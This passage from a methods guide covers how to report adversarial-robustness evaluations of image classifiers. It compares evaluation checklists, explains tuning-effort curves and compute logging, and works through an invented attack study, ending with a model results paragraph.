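The February 2019 evaluation checklist by Carlini and colleagues deals mainly with the attack. Its most important items are stating a precise threat model, running an adaptive attack, reporting accuracy on clean inputs and every attack setting, and releasing code and weights. Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and some of the strongest defences of the time didn't satisfy all of them. The checklist has no item on total compute, training seeds or error bars.

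The 2026 paper checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has 16 questions, including some on error bars and compute. Authors answer each with yes, no or "not applicable", and NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist. For error bars, authors should state what varied between runs, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. For compute, they should give the type of machine, its memory, the time for each run and an estimate of the total compute. They should also say whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because some runs failed.

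None of the NeurIPS questions is about how strong an attack is. A paper could answer yes to all of them and still report 60% robust accuracy, with correct error bars, for a model whose accuracy would fall to 1% under a better attack.

NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" when asked whether they report error bars, provided they justify it, and one of its sample justifications is that error bars would take too much computation. This is a fair reason not to train a model ten times, but it never justifies leaving out the sampling interval for the test images, which takes one line of arithmetic.

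The third list, McGill University's *Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), has more detail on tuning and code. It includes the range of settings tried, the method of choosing among them, the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and the average running time or energy use for each result. Shared code should come with the trained models and a table of results next to the commands that produce them.

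There is little evidence that reproducibility checklists improve research. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how NeurIPS used an earlier version of the McGill list in 2019. Error bars were marked as not applicable for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. The paper reports no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers.

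### Tuning effort

Trying more training settings usually produces a better best result, even if the method is no better. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore propose reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of settings tried. The researcher draws B settings at random, trains a model with each and sorts the validation scores from lowest, v₁, to highest, v_B. The expected best of n tries is then about

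$$\hat V_n=\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

Suppose five random settings give robust accuracies of 44%, 47%, 48%, 49% and 50% on validation images. The formula gives 47.6% for one try and 48.7% for two. The best of the five is 50%, so a researcher who tuned a new method five times and an identical baseline once would see an average gain of 2.4 points from tuning alone.

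In one experiment, Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression, a simple method, had the higher expected accuracy for up to about ten tries, and a neural network was better after that. A study that tried eight settings would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one that tried 40.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. In the example, averaging the better score over every pair of different runs gives 49.0% for two tries instead of 48.7%. A larger problem is that a curve estimated from only a few runs is unreliable. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two classifiers using different samples of 25 tries each, and whether one classifier's estimated curve ever rose above the other's depended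 on the sample. They provide a method and free software for drawing confidence bands around such curves, and their example uses 48 tries per model. At the 17.5 minutes Wong and colleagues needed for fast PGD training, 48 tries take 14 hours per method.

The formula and the bands assume settings drawn at random, so they don't apply to a grid of chosen values or to tuning by hand. A researcher who tuned by hand can still report the number of tries and the ranges. Tuning under a short attack can favour settings that mask gradients, so the chosen model needs a stronger final test.

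Some comparisons remain valid even when one method was tuned more than the other. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the less-tuned method wins, tuning it further would not reverse the result. If the more-tuned method wins, the extra tuning may explain the gain. A researcher with one graphics card can therefore learn something by beating a large laboratory's well-tuned baseline on the same images under the same attack, but little by losing to it.

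### Compute logs and failed runs

Few papers disclose their compute in full. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, used a language model to search about 6,500 papers on large general-purpose models and found the number of graphics cards in only 16.5%. The true share is probably higher, perhaps a quarter, because in a checked sample the software missed a third of the figures that people found. The team also surveyed authors about 140 papers that did give a number, and 46% said they had used more cards than they had published, while 15% said fewer. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the paper.

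Failed runs affect how readers should interpret a result. If a training method showed a gain only after 12 abandoned versions, the gain is more likely to be luck. But if an attack failed, 12 abandoned attacks that also found nothing make that failure somewhat more convincing, provided their code worked.

A log of runs is easy to keep on one machine but hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) answers "no" to the NeurIPS compute question because no running times were kept, and it makes no claim about efficiency. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also answers "no", but says that the experiments can be repeated on a modern graphics card in under 24 hours. That upper limit is more useful than no figure, because readers can judge from it whether they could repeat the work. A short script can keep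 the log by saving the command, start time, end time and outcome of every run.

### One list for a small study

The following list combines the three checklists and adds what a reader needs to judge a failed attack.

| Item | What to report | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal and knowledge, the type of change and ε | None |
| Hardware and precision | Card, memory, number format and software versions | None |
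| Total compute | Hours per run and for the whole project, including failed runs | None with a log |
| Tuning effort | Number and range of settings tried for each method, and how the researcher chose | Hours or days to tune every method equally |
| Attack | Loss, step size, steps, restarts and the curve of success against steps | Minutes to hours for the doubling test |
| Test inputs | Number, method of selection and any exclusions | Grows in proportion to the number |
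| Seeds | Seeds for choosing images, attacking and training, with the number of runs | A full training run for each new training seed |
| Intervals | The interval and the source of variation it covers | None for test images, repeated runs for anything else |
| Controls | Results on an undefended model, on planted adversarial examples and at a very large ε | Minutes |
| Released files | Code, weights, original and altered inputs, and the outcome for each input | None |

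Most items on the list take almost no computation. The exceptions are equal tuning, repeated training and long attacks on many inputs. A small study that lacks the computation for these should make narrower claims.

Recording the outcome for each input also allows a stricter summary. With several attacks a, the robust accuracy should be

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a\mathbf 1[\text{the model is right on image } i \text{ under attack } a]$$

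and not the lowest average for any single attack. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but break entirely different images, the model is right under both attacks on only 20% of images.

Releasing the exact weights saves other researchers the most work. Carlini and colleagues note that a team re-testing defences from one 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results, found that scores fell as papers needed more compute, even though the agents used little of their available time. It suggests that papers needing less compute more often require only testing a released model rather than training one.

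The altered inputs take up little space, so they are easy to share. Five hundred CIFAR-10 images and an altered version of each fill about 3 MB, and anyone can run them through a separate checking script. But if altered text still gets dangerous answers from a deployed chat model, it may be safer to share it only with the developer and with researchers who ask for it.

### Spending a fixed number of GPU hours

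For a study that attacks a finished model, a sensible order is:

1. Measure the speed, check clean accuracy and run the controls.
2. Try several short attacks with different losses on about 100 images, including one without gradients.
3. Work out how the defence might be misleading these attacks, and write an adaptive attack.
4. Run the best attack on the main sample, then test for convergence on the images that survive.
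5. Use any remaining time for more images.

The controls come first because they can show that a long run would be pointless. When Zhang and colleagues planted adversarial examples in "Ensemble everything everywhere", the attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of them. That result would have been enough to reject the evaluation before anyone ran the attack on a full test set.

Their later results show why the third step comes before the long run. A standard PGD attack with 500 steps left robust accuracy at 54.0%. They then ran the attack on a copy of the model that took a plain average over its layers instead of using CrossMax, and tested the altered images on the real defence. Accuracy fell to 32.6%. This was the largest drop, and it required understanding the defence but no extra steps. Averaging gradients over random draws lowered accuracy to 27.5%, and a different loss with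 more steps and draws lowered it to 11.3%, so compute also mattered.

The fourth and fifth steps draw on the same limited computing time. With the same number of passes, a researcher can run ten restarts on 200 images or one restart on 2,000. At 50% robust accuracy, the sampling margin is ±6.9 points with 200 images and ±2.2 with 2,000. A pilot on 100 images helps the researcher choose between them. If nine extra restarts lower accuracy by ten points, one restart on 2,000 images would give a precise figure that is about ten points too high. If the extra restarts don't lower accuracy, the larger sample is better. In doubtful cases, the stronger attack should take priority, because the researcher can calculate the sampling margin but not the share of adversarial examples that the attack missed.

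Training comparisons need a different plan, because evaluation can take longer than training. Five PGD training runs for each of two methods take about three hours at the speed Wong and colleagues reported. Running all of AutoAttack on those ten ResNet-18s with the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 15 hours at the speed Melis and colleagues measured. Running only the two APGD attacks on every model, then Square on a sample of the images that survive them, would take a little over four hours. The researcher has to set aside this evaluation time before choosing the number of training runs.

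### Matching the wording to the result

The table pairs each kind of result with the strongest wording it supports and with a common overclaim. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Supported wording | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | "The released model misclassifies 310 of 500 random test images within 8/255." | "This type of defence does not work." |
| Failed attack | "No adversarial input found with 1,000 steps and 10 restarts on 500 images." | "The model is robust." |
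| Certificate | "The verifier proved 350 of 1,000 images robust at 8/255 and timed out on 40." | "The model is certified robust." |
| Training comparison | "On ResNet-18, with 15 tuning runs each, A beat B by 1.2 points over five seeds (95% interval 0.5 to 1.9)." | "A is better than B." |
| Language-model test | "The judge marked at least one answer harmful for 62 of 100 requests, with 50 tries each. A person confirmed 55." | "The model is safe on 45% of requests." |
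| Transferred attack | "Text found on the small model worked on 15% of requests to the large one." | "The large model resists 85% of attacks." |
| Equivalence test | "The 90% interval lay within the margin of 0.5 points set beforehand." | "There is no difference." |
| Inconclusive comparison | "Two runs per method could not rule out a gain of 3 points." | "The defence does not help." |
| Failed reproduction | "The released code gave 47% here and 53% in the original paper. The cause is unknown." | "The published result is false." |

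Many of the overclaims leave out the conditions of the test. The number of steps and the model's size are especially easy to omit when summarising a result in the abstract. NeurIPS asks that claims in the abstract match how far the results are likely to generalise, so the abstract should also state the conditions that limit a result.

When an attack fails, the report should also give the control results and the success curve so that readers can judge the attack for themselves, because calling it "strong" or "extensive" is not evidence that it was.

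### An invented study, from log to paragraph

In this invented example, a researcher downloads a large, adversarially trained WideResNet for CIFAR-10. Its developers claim 66% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, and the researcher tries to show that the figure is too high. The machine has one RTX 5070 and runs 100 forward-backward passes a second on this model. Before any attack, the model correctly classifies 450 of 500 randomly chosen test images.

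| Run | Minutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First PGD run | 90 | Discarded because the code scaled pixel values twice |
| Undefended control, 100 images | 1 | Broke all 96 that the control had classified correctly |
| Eight values of ε, 50 images | 3 | Accuracy fell steadily and reached zero |
| Four step sizes, 50 images | 5 | Chose 2/255 |
| Planted adversarial examples, 50 images | 6 | Found 49 |
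| PGD, DLR loss, 1,000 steps, 10 restarts, 500 images | 558 | 325 survived |
| Targeted APGD, nine classes, 100 steps each, on the 325 | 48 | 321 survived |
| Another 1,000 steps per restart of PGD, 100 random survivors | 167 | Broke none |
| Square, 5,000 queries, the same 100 survivors | 33 | Broke none |

The total is 911 minutes, or 15.2 hours. The final robust accuracy is 64.2% (321 of 500 images), with a Wilson interval of 59.9% to 68.3%. The two checks on survivors broke none of 100 images, so each check would probably have broken at most 3% of all 321 survivors, lowering robust accuracy by no more than about two points.

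A results paragraph based on this log could read:

> The released model classified 450 of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack and 321 under attack (64.2%, with a 95% sampling interval of 59.9% to 68.3%). The attacker knew the weights and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. PGD with the DLR loss, 1,000 steps and 10 restarts broke 125 images, and targeted APGD broke four more. We tried another 1,000 PGD steps per restart and 5,000 Square queries on 100 of the remaining images, and broke none. The PGD code broke every correctly classified image on an undefended control model and found 49 of 50 planted adversarial examples. The developers' figure of 66% is within the sampling interval, so these attacks did not refute it. The remaining images may still have adversarial examples that all three attacks missed. The project took 15.2 hours on one RTX 5070 in 32-bit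 arithmetic, including 1.5 hours lost to a coding error. The code, random seeds, altered images and per-image outcomes are available with this report.

The paragraph does not say that the study confirmed the 66%, because the interval also includes 61% and a better attack could lower the count further. It says nothing about the training method, because the researcher tested only one set of weights.

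The log also shows how the researcher could have used the time better. Targeted APGD took 48 minutes and broke four images that PGD had missed in more than nine hours. If the researcher had run it first on a small sample, they might have chosen fewer PGD restarts and more images. With the planned settings, the PGD run would have taken nearly eight days on the full test set.

### Do strict standards exclude small studies?

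One objection to these standards is that people with little compute can't meet them. Repeated training, equal tuning and long attacks are routine for a large laboratory but may take weeks on one GPU. If reviewers insist on them, the field could lose useful work and leave robustness research to the companies whose models most need outside testing.

A narrower claim usually needs less evidence. Demonstrating a successful attack on a public model requires no repeated training. A comparison on one small network can be sound if the report confines its conclusion to that network. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and it accepts a justified "no" on any item of its paper checklist.

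This reply works less well for someone proposing a defence, because an attacker may have more than one graphics card. But the defence's developer can release the weights so that others can run longer tests.

A narrow claim may also be sound but hard to publish. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines have a separate category for negative results, but require them to be surprising, important and grounded in deeper analysis. The invented study above would probably not qualify, since it failed to refute a plausible number. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), on research done with AI agents, raises the related concern that two equally able researchers with unequal compute will produce unequal bodies of work, and that employers may attribute the difference to ability.

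The evidence on whether modest hardware hurts a paper's chances of publication is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four graphics cards, so modest hardware does not rule out publication. Rejected papers at one conference used fewer cards on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. These figures aren't specific to robustness research, and they leave out projects that researchers never started because they lacked the hardware.

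Reviewers can reduce the burden on researchers without accepting weaker evidence for the same claim. They can ask everyone for the items that take little effort, and ask for more runs only when the wording depends on them. If a paper says that method A beats method B in general, a reviewer can ask for either tests on more networks or a claim limited to the one network tested. The second option takes a minute and needs no more computing, so it is open to someone with a single graphics card.
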